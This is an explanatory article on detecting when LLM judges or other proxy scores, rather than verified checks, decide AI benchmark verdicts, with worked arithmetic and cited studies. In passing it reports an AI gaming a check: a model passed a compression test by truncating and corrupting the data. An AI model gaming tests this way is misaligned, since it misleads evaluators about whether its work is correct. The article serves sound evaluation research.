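# Detecting when proxy judgments rather than ground truth decide AI evaluation verdicts

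## What it means for a proxy judgment to decide a verdict

An AI evaluation gives a system a set of tasks, scores its outputs, and combines the scores into a verdict. The verdict is a conclusion that somebody acts on, such as "model A is better than model B" or "model A is good enough to release." Some scores establish a fact, such as whether a sum is right. Others are estimates, often made by a second AI model, of something no program can check, such as whether a summary is fair. The combined score looks the same whichever kind of score went into it.

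A verified check is a scoring step meant to establish the property of interest directly, such as trying a key in a lock. A proxy judgment is a score that stands in for the property. For example, a long queue outside a restaurant is usually a fair guide to good food, but occasionally people are queuing because the restaurant is giving out vouchers.

Most proxies in AI evaluation are themselves models. A judge is a language model prompted to grade an output or compare two. A shop might use one to mark whether each reply from its support chatbot answers the customer. A reward model is trained to give outputs a numerical score, which developers use in training or to pick the best of several answers. It is similar to a film service's model that predicts star ratings from what viewers liked before.

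Judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge got one criterion wrong, which was whether an assistant had avoided revealing its hidden instructions. A user had asked the assistant to paste a secret key from a file. The assistant refused, but it explained the refusal by naming the hidden rule. The judge saw a refusal and passed the response, while the human label was a fail.

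Finally, an aggregation rule turns the component scores into a verdict. The customer-service benchmark *CXBench* (2026) uses a gate, under which a run succeeds only if it passes an outcome check, a rule-based check and a judge. The judge can therefore take successes away but never add one. Other evaluations use a weighted sum, an override or a tie-break. The harm a judge's errors do depends on this rule as well as on its error rate. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) used one judge to choose among candidate answers to 30 questions. When the judge chose freely, it got 3 right, compared with 6 for a simple majority vote among the candidates. When the judge could overrule the majority only with an answer found word for word in the retrieved evidence, the total rose to 8. The sample is tiny, and the second rule also let in answers from a separate repair step,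 so not all of the gain comes from restraining the judge.

### "Verified" is a matter of degree

Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, describe a "trust spectrum" for mathematics. At the soft end, a computer tests a formula numerically. In the middle, a computer algebra system confirms it symbolically. At the hard end, a proof checker such as Lean verifies every line of a formal proof, so a human reader has to inspect only the problem statement, the definitions and the axioms. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) is less optimistic, arguing that if an AI writes a formal proof too long for people to read, the evaluator ends up trusting the system under evaluation. That seems too strong for the proof itself, since the checker covers every line however long the proof is. The worry does apply to the formal statement, which may not match the original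 problem.

Unit tests, the small programs that check whether code behaves as required, can misjudge whether code is correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests reject working code because it doesn't match an implementation detail the prompt never mentioned, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

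Matching an answer against a reference string can mark a correct answer wrong. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, describes a model that computes the right dividend but scores zero because it writes "19,000 crore" where the reference has "Rs. 19,000 crore".

Expert opinion is even weaker, because experts disagree. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority 51% of the time. An evaluator could quote either figure as "agreement with experts".

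### The counterfactual test

In a hypothetical evaluation of 1,000 tasks, verified checks score 600 and a judge scores the other 400. The developer will release a system that passes at least 750 tasks.

| System | Passes on verified tasks (of 600) | Passes on judged tasks (of 400) | Total (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 420 | 340 | 760 |
| B | 450 | 260 | 710 |

A beats B by 50 and clears the bar. B leads by 30 on the tasks where somebody established the answer.

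This pattern occurs in real benchmarks. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests financial research skills. GPT-5 leads the track that can be checked against a database, with a normalised score of 100.0 to Doubao-Seed-1.8's 92.1. But Doubao-Seed-1.8 ranks first overall, 96.8 to 95.4, because of its scores on two tracks that judges grade in part or in full.

Under the counterfactual definition used here, a component is **decisive** when changing it within its plausible error, with all else fixed, changes the verdict. Testing whether the judge decided that A wins means holding the verified results fixed, varying the judge's results across the range of error that the evidence supports, and recomputing the verdict. Without the restriction to plausible error, almost every proxy would count as decisive, because some absurd set of scores would flip almost any result.

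A clears the release bar by ten passes. If tests on similar outputs show that the judge gets about one in ten wrong, it would have made about 40 errors on A's 400 judged tasks. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel, so only the difference between them matters. If the judge wrongly accepted eleven more outputs than it wrongly rejected, A's true total is 749, one short of the bar, and the developer should not release it. Forty errors are more than enough to produce that imbalance, so the judge is decisive for the release verdict unless someone has shown that the errors are mostly wrong rejections.

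A's win over B would be overturned only if the judge had made a larger error that favoured A over B. B is ahead without the judged tasks, so A's lead comes from them. Whether the judge decided the win depends on whether an error of that size and direction is plausible, which can't be determined from the totals alone.

### Contributed, decided, wrong

People who criticise a judge-based result tend to run together three different claims about it.

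In one sense, a proxy judgment helps decide a verdict whenever its scores count toward the total. This is true of every mixed evaluation, so it isn't very informative. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a judge scores 65.1% of the checks and programs score the rest. Ranking ten models by either part gives nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be identical order). The judge supplies most of the score without clearly deciding the ranking, although models with neighbouring ranks could still swap places.

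A proxy judgment decided a verdict if the verdict would have been different had the proxy judgment been different. Philosophers of causation discuss a close parallel in voting. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, argue that a person who votes for the winner is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) puts the degree of responsibility at 1 in the 6–5 case, where any one of the winner's voters could have changed the result. At 11–0 it is 1/6, because all eleven voters contributed but none decided the result, and five other votes must change before any single vote matters.

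In the 6–5 case, several voters can be decisive at once, and so can several parts of an evaluation. If faulty unit tests had wrongly passed a net eleven of A's 420 verified tasks, correcting those errors would also put A below the release bar. Errors in the verified part could therefore still change the verdict, even if the judge was shown to be decisive.

Showing that a proxy decided a verdict doesn't show that the proxy was wrong, which takes evidence about the outputs themselves. Pall scored the same answers from twelve models to 406 questions on Indian financial regulation in several ways. Under string matching, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last. Under a rule that accepted an answer if either the string match or a judge accepted it, the same model tied for first, because the judge accepted 93.9% of the answers that the string match had rejected. All twelve models scored between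 94.1% and 98.0% under that rule, a range of about 16 questions, so a modest judge error could reorder them. The judge decided the ranking, but it may also have been right much of the time, since string matching can reject a correct answer over a missing "Rs."

A proxy can also be wrong without deciding the verdict. If A had passed 580 of the verified tasks and B had passed 150, A's lead of 430 would have exceeded the number of judged tasks, so no errors by the judge could have reversed the ranking.

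### Measuring a judge's error

Applying the test requires an estimate of how often the judge errs and in which direction. The usual way to get one is to run the judge on outputs that already have gold labels, the answers treated as correct, which come from a verified check or from expert graders. Here is an invented set of 200:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: correct | 178 | 7 | 185 |
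| Gold label: incorrect | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

The judge accepts 178 of the 185 correct outputs, so its sensitivity is 96%. It rejects 3 of the 15 incorrect outputs, so its specificity is 20%. It matches the gold label on 181 of all 200 outputs, so raw agreement is 90.5%.

The judge's 90.5% agreement with the gold labels is lower than the 92.5% it would get by accepting every output, since 185 of the 200 outputs are correct. Because so few outputs are incorrect, the judge's failure on them has little effect on raw agreement. If the same judge were given 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, it would accept about 96 of the correct ones and reject about 20 of the incorrect ones, so its agreement would drop to about 58%.

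The rates in the table are close to real ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

Those were models from 2024 and 2025, and the best judges have since done far better on at least some tasks. Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which the judge in the table would score 58. Their best judge scored 94.7 on research reports and 89.4 on the records of coding agents, compared with 94.5 and 90.5 for human annotators. They had removed ambiguous criteria beforehand, which probably raised all the scores, yet the weakest judge scored only 51.6 on the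 reports, where random guessing would score 50. An error rate that is plausible for one judge on one kind of task may therefore be badly wrong for another judge or task.

Cohen's kappa is the common correction for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge's verdicts and the gold labels were unrelated but the share of accepts and rejects in each stayed the same. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the table, the judge accepts 95% of outputs and the gold label is "accept" for 92.5%, so $p_e$ = 0.95 × 0.925 + 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.8825. Kappa is then (0.905 − 0.8825) / (1 − 0.8825), or about 0.19.

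Agreement corrected for chance, measured by kappa, is often much lower than raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. With two evenly split labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Chance probably explains only part of the drop, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them. Sorani and colleagues report a simpler case, in which three models judged the code that supported mathematical proofs. The models agreed with the human verdict 54.2% of the time, exactly what a judge would score by always giving the most common verdict. Their kappa was 0.26, so the judgments did carry some information.

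Kappa also varies with the mix of cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes (88%). When 52 of those agreements are "yes", kappa is 0.18. When 27 are "yes" and 26 are "no", kappa is 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds the same effect with sensitivity and specificity held constant, and reports that kappa starts to mislead once the more common answer exceeds about 60% of cases. A low kappa may therefore reflect a poor judge or just a lopsided sample. The four counts in the two-by-two table show which and, unlike raw agreement or kappa, also show the direction of the errors.

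### Rankings and bars

A verdict can rank systems ("A beats B") or compare a score with a threshold ("A passes 750"). The same judge can be adequate for one kind of verdict and useless for the other, because a judge that scores every system too high may preserve their order while raising every score above the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues saw this with two judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The judges' scores for 19 models correlated at about 0.94, but Qwen3-235B was consistently more lenient. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the judges' rankings are stable, but that their scores should not be used as absolute measures of quality without calibration.

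Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the arithmetic for a bar. They count failures, so a bar of 75% passes becomes a tolerance of 25% failures. If $\alpha$ is the tolerance, the matching failure rate on the judge's scale is

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

where TPR is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags (its specificity, in the terms used above) and FPR is the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake (one minus its sensitivity). For the judge in the two-by-two table these are 0.20 and about 0.04, which gives 0.04 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.08. A system that truly fails a quarter of its tasks would appear to fail 8% of them. A system that got every task wrong would still pass 80% and clear a 75% bar.

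Rankings from the same judge are more reliable. If its error rates are the same for both systems, the better one still scores higher on average. However, a true gap of ten percentage points shrinks to 1.6, which chance variation over 400 tasks could easily hide.

The weak point is the condition that the judge's error rates are equal across systems. In the running example, B passes 65% of the judged tasks, which is below the 80% floor, so the judge cannot be that lenient toward B. But the totals don't rule out that it is that lenient toward A. An error rate that differs between the compared systems is a system-dependent judge error, and it can cause the worse system to rank first.

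## Tracing every score to what produced it

Applying the counterfactual test requires knowing which scores came from the judge, but results files often leave that out. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format*, which documents the files that the company's evaluation software compares, requires only an identifier and a number called the reward for each item. The reward is usually 0 or 1, but it can also be partial credit or a judge's score. A reader can't tell whether a 1 came from a unit test or a judge unless the evaluator adds a label.

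*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for evaluation results, with a public database that covers more than 22,000 models. The run-level record can hold the judge's name and prompt. The per-item record holds the score and whether the answer was correct, but it has no dedicated field for the scorer, and the link from an item to a particular run-level score is optional. These fields are enough to trace each score to its scorer if one judge scored everything, but not if a judge scored only the answers that a string match had rejected.

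Converting old logs into the new format can also change what a score means. When a log from Inspect, an evaluation framework, has no score for an item, the converter itself compares the answer with the reference. The converter for another framework, lm-eval-harness, instead enters a 0 and marks the answer incorrect. If a scorer crashed, the converted log could therefore show the answer as wrong.

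### The scoring record

The remedy is a scoring record, a table with one row for each item and system. These rows come from a hypothetical coding benchmark in which an output must pass unit tests and satisfy a judge that the code does what the user requested.

| Item | System | Final value | Set by | Version and prompt | What the scorer could see | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | C | pass | tests and judge | test suite 3; judge 2.1, prompt 5 | tests: final files; judge: code and test output | none |
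| 17 | D | fail | judge | judge 2.1, prompt 5 | code and test output | tests: pass (overruled) |
| 18 | C | fail | tests | test suite 3 | final files | judge: pass (overruled) |
| 19 | both | excluded | judge | judge 2.1, prompt 1 | question only | reason given: ambiguous |

"Set by" lists every scorer that could have changed the final value on its own. On item 17, either the tests or the judge could have failed system C, so both are listed. If both had failed it, neither could have changed the result alone, and the cell would read "neither alone".

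The version column matters because scorers change. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two reports that put nominally the same model about ten points apart on the same coding benchmark, a gap they could not explain after an afternoon of reading. They then scored twelve benchmark papers on how much each disclosed. On the field covering the benchmark's version, task subset and grader, all four older, single-answer benchmarks got full marks, but seven of the eight agent benchmarks got half marks. This is only a rough guide to how well papers disclose their graders, because one person did the scoring in a single pass and the field mixes the grader with other details. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ask for the date of the run, because providers silently point the same model name at a new model. They mean the tested model,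 but a judge reached through an API can change in the same way.

Naming the judge once for the whole evaluation may not be enough. In *RSI Arena* (2026), GPT-6 Luna scored seven of the nine benchmarks that use a judge. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored the other two, which test responses to harmful requests, because the service that provided GPT-6 Luna refused to grade some of those responses.

The evidence column separates judges that would otherwise look alike. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge working only from supplied text cannot inspect files, query a database or run code. If an agent reports that it saved a corrected spreadsheet, such a judge can assess the report but not the spreadsheet. The judge in *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of work on professional spreadsheets, runs in the same software environment as the agent it grades. It may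 open the input file and run code to check a claim, but it may not do the task itself or give credit for content missing from the response. A pass from this judge rests on better evidence than a pass from a text-only judge, even if both use the same language model.

The last column preserves the scores that did not become final. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute develops, keeps the old value of a corrected score in a history, with the name of whoever changed it and a place for the reason. Rescoring a whole log is riskier. By default Inspect puts the new scores beside the old ones, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, but an overwrite option deletes the old ones. An evaluator who overwrites string-match results with a judge's scores can no longer tell where the two disagreed.

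### What each aggregation rule lets a judge do

Once the record is complete, the evaluator can count the items on which the judge could have affected the result. The aggregation rule determines which items those are.

| Aggregation rule | What the judge can do | Where the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Raise or lower any total | Totals that the verified part neither secures nor rules out |
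| Gate (all must pass) | Take passes away | Items that passed every other check |
| String match, with a judge as fallback | Add passes | Items that the string match rejected |
| Override | Replace another scorer's result | Items on which the rule allows a replacement |
| Tie-break | Settle ties | Ties |
| Choice among candidate answers | Pick which answer gets a score | Items with both right and wrong candidates |

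*SQBench* (2026) tests agents on 220 workplace tasks. On tasks where quality matters, it uses a weighted sum of a judge's score and automated checks. The weights differ by task, and the benchmark's developers fixed them before the evaluation. This stops anyone from tuning the weights to favour a system, but it doesn't limit how much the judge can affect the total score.

Suppose verified checks have a weight of 0.7, a judge's score has a weight of 0.3, and the pass mark is 0.75. A perfect verified score contributes only 0.70, so no system can pass without points from the judge. A system with a verified score below about 0.64 fails even if the judge gives it full marks. For any verified score above that, the judge's score decides whether the system passes. In a ranking, a ten-point lead on the verified checks adds seven points to the total, and the judge can reverse it by scoring the other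 system more than about 23 points higher. Whether judges' scores ever differ that much between systems depends on their variance, which needs to be measured separately.

When a judge is the fallback for string matching, it sees only answers that failed to match the reference, so it usually judges more answers from weaker systems. Suppose system E matches on 90 of 100 questions and system F on 50, and all the remaining answers are wrong. A judge that accepts a fifth of these wrong answers adds 2 passes for E and 10 for F, which cuts the gap from 40 points to 32. Pall's judge accepted 93.9% of one model's unmatched answers. At that rate, the gap would be less than three points. A lenient judge can therefore erase most of the gap between two systems without being biased toward either.

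**Override.** A judge has the most power when it can override a verified result, turning a pass into a fail or the reverse. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) rules this out. On its office tasks, the judge cannot change the results of the rule-based checks, which the benchmark keeps as a separate score. On its coding tasks, the judge's score is for reference only and does not count toward the headline result.

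When a judge can overrule a default, Zhang and colleagues recommend stating what the default is, what evidence the judge needs to overrule it, and how often the judge did so, split by whether the change helped or hurt. The scoring record already contains the data for that count.

A tie-break rule that seldom applies can still let a judge decide the winner. This happens if, for example, two systems each pass 80 tests and the rule sends ties to a judge. Ties become more common when an evaluation has few items or when the leading systems pass nearly all of them.

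**Choice among candidate answers.** This is the easiest rule to miss. A system writes several answers to each question, a judge or reward model picks one, and an exact-match check scores it. Every score is then verified, but the system's total still depends on the proxy's choices. The record should therefore keep the rejected candidates, because the choice can change a question's score only when some candidates are right and others are wrong.

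### A gate where the judge accounts for the whole difference

In the hypothetical coding benchmark, systems C and D each attempt 100 tasks. Both pass the unit tests on the same 80.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 80 | 80 |
| Passed the tests, then failed the judge | 8 | 24 |
| Final passes | 72 | 56 |

All 16 points of C's lead come from the judge's rejections, because the unit tests did not separate the systems. The results page would show the lead on a benchmark with unit tests, which would make it sound better grounded than it is.

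D would win 73 to 72 if the judge had wrongly rejected 17 of D's outputs and made no other errors. D would also win, 66 to 65, if the judge had wrongly rejected ten of D's outputs and wrongly accepted seven of C's. The quickest check is to have someone read all 32 rejections, then a sample of the 128 outputs that passed. If most of D's rejections were correct and the sample contains few wrong acceptances, C's lead is probably real.

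Gates become stricter as the number of criteria grows, so a small error rate on each criterion can have a large effect on the task's result. *GDP.xlsx* counts an attempt as a pass only if it earns the full reward. If a task has 20 criteria and the judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a response meets, a perfect response passes with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, assuming independent errors. The errors may not be independent, because the judge in *GDP.xlsx* grades all the criteria in one session.

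*KWBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise the real problem in a piece of professional work. A judge checks each response against a gate of mandatory criteria. On the 26 tasks where both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed this gate, their average scores were 0.816 and 0.819. Any sizeable gap between their overall scores must therefore come mostly from which tasks each model passed.

*KWBench* defends its gate with two arguments. The first is that the top eight models score similarly on the tasks they passed, between 76.6% and 84.1%, whereas a noisy gate would have let through responses of widely varying quality. This is unconvincing, because a gate that rejected responses at random would leave each model's average about the same, so models of similar quality would still score similarly. The second is that the criteria concern facts about the response more than taste. In 74% of tasks,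 for example, a mandatory criterion tests whether the model avoided a specific, predicted mistake. This argument is better, since such criteria are easier to judge. But a judge can still misread them, and only a comparison with human labels would show how often.

### Judges that remove questions

A judge can also affect a verdict by filtering which questions enter the test set, even if it scores no answers. Singh, Su and Howard (2026), in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, built a test of whether models can answer a question by combining several database tables. They started with an existing collection that pairs each question with a database query meant to answer it. Filtering by the number and size of the tables left 2,258 questions. GPT-5 then judged whether each query matched the meaning of its question, and they kept the 1,024 questions whose queries it approved.

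The judge's decisions were checked against human labels on 15 questions it had kept and 15 it had rejected. They matched on 21 of the 30 (70%). Of the other nine, the judge had rejected seven that people would have kept and kept two that people would have rejected.

The instructions probably explain most of this imbalance. The prompt told the judge to answer "Yes" only when confident that the query and the question were equivalent, so any doubt led to an exclusion. The judge also received only a summary of the database's structure, which included column names but no data. It may have rejected some questions because the names didn't make clear what the columns contained.

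Extrapolated to the whole collection, the audit suggests that the judge rejected roughly 580 good questions and kept roughly 140 bad ones. These estimates are very loose because the audit covered only 15 questions in each group. The 95% interval runs from about 25% to 70% for the share of rejected questions that were good, and from about 4% to 38% for the share of kept questions that were bad.

Singh and colleagues regard the caution as a virtue, because it leaves a smaller test with fewer faulty questions. That is reasonable if the lost questions resemble the ones that remain. If the judge tended to reject complicated queries, the test would favour systems that do well on simple ones. Suppose one system leads another by three points, or about 31 questions, on the 1,024 that remain. If the other system leads by a little over five points on the 580 lost questions, restoring them would erase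 the difference. Readers could not detect this from the published scores. An evaluator needs to keep the excluded questions, have people review a sample of them, and run the systems on those that the judge rejected by mistake.

The study also shows why the direction of a judge's errors needs checking against the counts. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, filtered the training data and scored the final results by deciding whether a model's answer meant the same as the reference answer. In an audit of 57 answers, Singh and colleagues report eight wrong rejections and one wrong acceptance. But they also report a precision of 70.37% for acceptances and 96.67% for rejections. Precision is the share of a judge's decisions of one kind that are right, so these figures imply that 19 of 27 acceptances and 29 of 30 rejections were correct. The judge would then have made eight wrong acceptances and one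 wrong rejection, which would make it lenient rather than cautious. Perhaps the percentages are really shares of the human labels, which would fit the stated counts. The two-by-two table of counts would show which reading is right.

Filters that run after the systems have answered carry an extra risk because they can remove different items for different systems. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), one test adds "None of the above" to multiple-choice questions. A model first judges whether that option would make sense. If not, the evaluation skips the question and logs the reason. It also skips any question the tested model got wrong in its original form, so two models' scores can cover different sets of questions.

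Judge failures can also remove attempts from a score. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* drops an attempt from the combined score when its text is too long for the judge or when every call to the judge fails. A system that writes long outputs could lose more attempts this way, and they might be its worst or its best. The benchmark keeps the rule-based score and the error for each dropped attempt, so an evaluator can check whether the dropped attempts were strong or weak. *GDP.xlsx* excludes attempts that end in an error, including those that time out after 60 minutes. These exclusions don't involve a judge, but a system that times out on hard tasks would avoid having some failures counted. In all these cases, the scoring record should keep a row for each missing item and give the number of exclusions for each system.

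### One judge under different decision rules

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the aggregation rule matters by holding the judge and the candidate answers fixed. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in four ways and pooled the four versions' answers. The questions were 500 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

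They compared four ways of choosing an answer. Three were simple: take the first candidate, take the majority answer, or let the judge choose freely. The fourth restricted the judge. On HotpotQA, the restricted rule worked with the majority answer $m$, the judge's choice $s$ and a "repair" $r$, which is a new answer from a separate step. If $c(x) = 1$ when answer $x$ appears word for word in the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, the rule returned

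$$
\begin{cases}
s & \text{if } c(s)=1 \text{ and } c(m)=0\\
r & \text{if } c(r)=1 \text{ and } c(m)=c(s)=0\\
m & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The judge could therefore replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one only if the wrong answer appeared in the documents and the correct one did not. This condition is crude because it rejects correct paraphrases and because a phrase can appear in a document without answering the question.

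| Way of choosing | GSM8K correct | Gain from the restricted rule, in points (95% interval) | HotpotQA correct | Gain from the restricted rule, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4% | 2.8 (1.2 to 4.6) | 15.33% | 2.00 (0.33 to 4.00) |
| Majority vote | 55.8% | 2.4 (0.4 to 4.6) | 15.33% | 2.00 (0.67 to 3.67) |
| Judge chooses freely | 56.8% | 1.4 (−0.2 to 3.0) | 15.67% | 1.67 (0.33 to 3.33) |
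| Restricted rule | 58.2% | | 17.33% | |

When free to choose, the judge got only five more answers right than a majority vote on GSM8K and one more on HotpotQA. It had limited room to do better, because all the candidates agreed on 352 of the 500 GSM8K questions and 172 of the 300 HotpotQA questions.

The restricted rule did better on both sets, but the GSM8K result isn't evidence for restricting a judge, because the rule never used the judge's choice on arithmetic. It returned the repair if the repair passed a consistency check, and the majority answer otherwise. Zhang and colleagues read the gain as support for checks that a program can run.

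That leaves HotpotQA, where the restricted rule got five more questions right than the free judge. The interval in the table excludes zero, but an exact test that counts only the questions where the two methods differed gives p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Some of that gain may also have come from repairs, which the other methods could not use.

The 30-question comparison mentioned earlier used HotpotQA questions separate from the 120 questions on which Zhang and colleagues developed the restricted rule. They fixed the rule before running the 30 questions once. The restricted rule got 8 right, the majority vote 6, taking the first candidate 4, and the free judge 3. The restricted rule led the free judge by 16.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 30.0, p = 0.06) and the majority vote by 6.7 points (0.0 to 16.7, p = 0.50).

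Their decision log shows where the improvement came from. The restricted rule kept the majority answer on 22 questions, used the judge's choice on 4 and a repair on 4. No correct majority answer became wrong, and two wrong ones became right. So of the five questions gained over the free judge, three came from returning to the majority vote and two from the replacements, which may have been the judge's choices or repairs.

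The sample is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' description of the free judge as actively harmful on this set. The judge got three fewer questions right than the majority vote, which gives a p-value of 0.25 even if it never beat the majority on any question, and a higher one otherwise. On the larger HotpotQA set, the free judge came out one question ahead.

They also scored each step of a model's reasoning on seven qualities, including logical validity and support from the retrieved documents, and used the combined score as a reward in training. If a step scored below 0.5 on either of those two qualities, it received the lower of the two scores, so high scores on the other qualities could not compensate. Training with this reward gave no detectable improvement over the same training method without it. In a trial on 100 HotpotQA questions, the model answered 19 correctly with the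 full reward and 18 with the ordinary one. Removing any one of the seven qualities gave between 18 and 20 correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that separate scores are useful when they limit which answers a judge may choose, but useless when summed into one number. Their experiments don't isolate that difference, because they used the summed scores to train a model and the limits to select among finished answers. They also used only one 3-billion-parameter model, one 7-billion-parameter judge and one training run per method. Both models are very small by late-2026 standards, and a stronger judge might do much better with a free choice. The design of the comparison is still reusable. Anyone who has saved the candidate answers and the judge's choices can apply several decision rules to them and see whether the verdict changes.

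## Testing whether the verified part is ground truth

A scoring record shows which results came from a verified check, but not whether those results are right. A program that returns the same answer every time can still be a proxy, because it establishes only what it tests, and the verdict is usually broader than that. For example, when a patch passes twelve unit tests, the verdict that it fixes the bug is still an inference from that result.

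A check may cover less than the claim it is meant to verify. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task in which some compressed data had to be smaller than a baseline. The test compared only the two lengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by cutting off the end of the data, which corrupted it.

The check may also be stricter than the claim. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task in which the model had to fix a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignored type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name which doesn't appear in the task description, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.

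Occasionally the check itself is wrong. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the original developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" do the same thing as "is one of". According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, the benchmark's tests still require this behaviour, so a correct solution fails.

Like a judge, a verified check can accept an output that lacks the claimed property (a wrongful pass) or reject one that has it (a wrongful failure).

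### Estimating wrongful passes and wrongful failures

The evaluator first writes down the property that the verdict claims, such as "the patch resolves the reported problem". For each system, they then draw one random sample of outputs that passed and another of outputs that failed. If a system passes 90% of its tasks, a single random sample of 100 outputs would include only about ten failures, too few to estimate how many were wrongly failed. Experts then compare each output with the task, without knowing which system produced it or what the check decided.

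Let $p$ be the share of outputs that passed, $w_p$ the share of sampled passes that the experts reject, and $w_f$ the share of sampled failures that they accept. The corrected success rate is

$$p(1 - w_p) + (1 - p)\,w_f$$

In the running example, A passed 420 of the 600 verified tasks and B passed 450. Suppose experts review 50 passes and 50 failures from each system. They reject 5 of A's passes and 9 of B's, and they accept 2 failures from each. A's corrected total is 420 × 0.90 + 180 × 0.04, or about 385. B's is 450 × 0.82 + 150 × 0.04, or 375, so B now trails by about 10 tasks instead of leading by 30.

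Samples of this size are too small to decide between A and B, though. The 95% interval for the corrected difference runs roughly from A leading by 70 to B leading by 50. The evaluator should review more outputs or report that the verified part doesn't establish which system is better.

Hiding the author matters because reviewers hold AI-written code to a different standard. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents said they would probably accept new tests written by a person once the tests had passed the automated checks. Only 61.5% said so when an AI had written them. Respondents may behave differently when reviewing real code, but hiding the author takes little effort.

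Reviewers also need a third option besides "correct" and "incorrect". *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses an audit of patches that had passed a benchmark's tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix. The auditors read 77 of them and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The true share of incorrect patches among the 77 could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%. That range doesn't apply to passing patches in general, because the auditors picked these from a pool of suspicious ones.

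Estimates of how often incorrect code passes its tests vary widely. For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), reviewers checked 216 patches that had passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and rejected 4 (1.85%). The rate may be low because a debugging task starts from a program that is already nearly right, which leaves less for the tests to miss.

Yao and colleagues found far more by having an AI agent read each passing attempt and write new tests for any requirement the attempt seemed to violate. The agent kept only tests that the benchmark's reference solution passed, and a second agent removed tests of anything the task hadn't requested. Of 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five coding benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose developers had written their tests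 by hand to avoid this problem.

Anyone can rerun those tests, which makes them better evidence than a judge's opinion. But a model still decided what each task required, so the 34.4% depends partly on a proxy judgment. The audit also covered only passes, so it could lower a system's score but never raise it.

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which software project maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Maintainers run a project and decide whether to merge the changes that outside contributors propose through pull requests into the main code. METR wanted to know how many of the AI-written patches they would merge.

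The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real bug reports from 12 Python projects. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the tasks. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The pull requests came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each one, though it concedes that they could sometimes have guessed.

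Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

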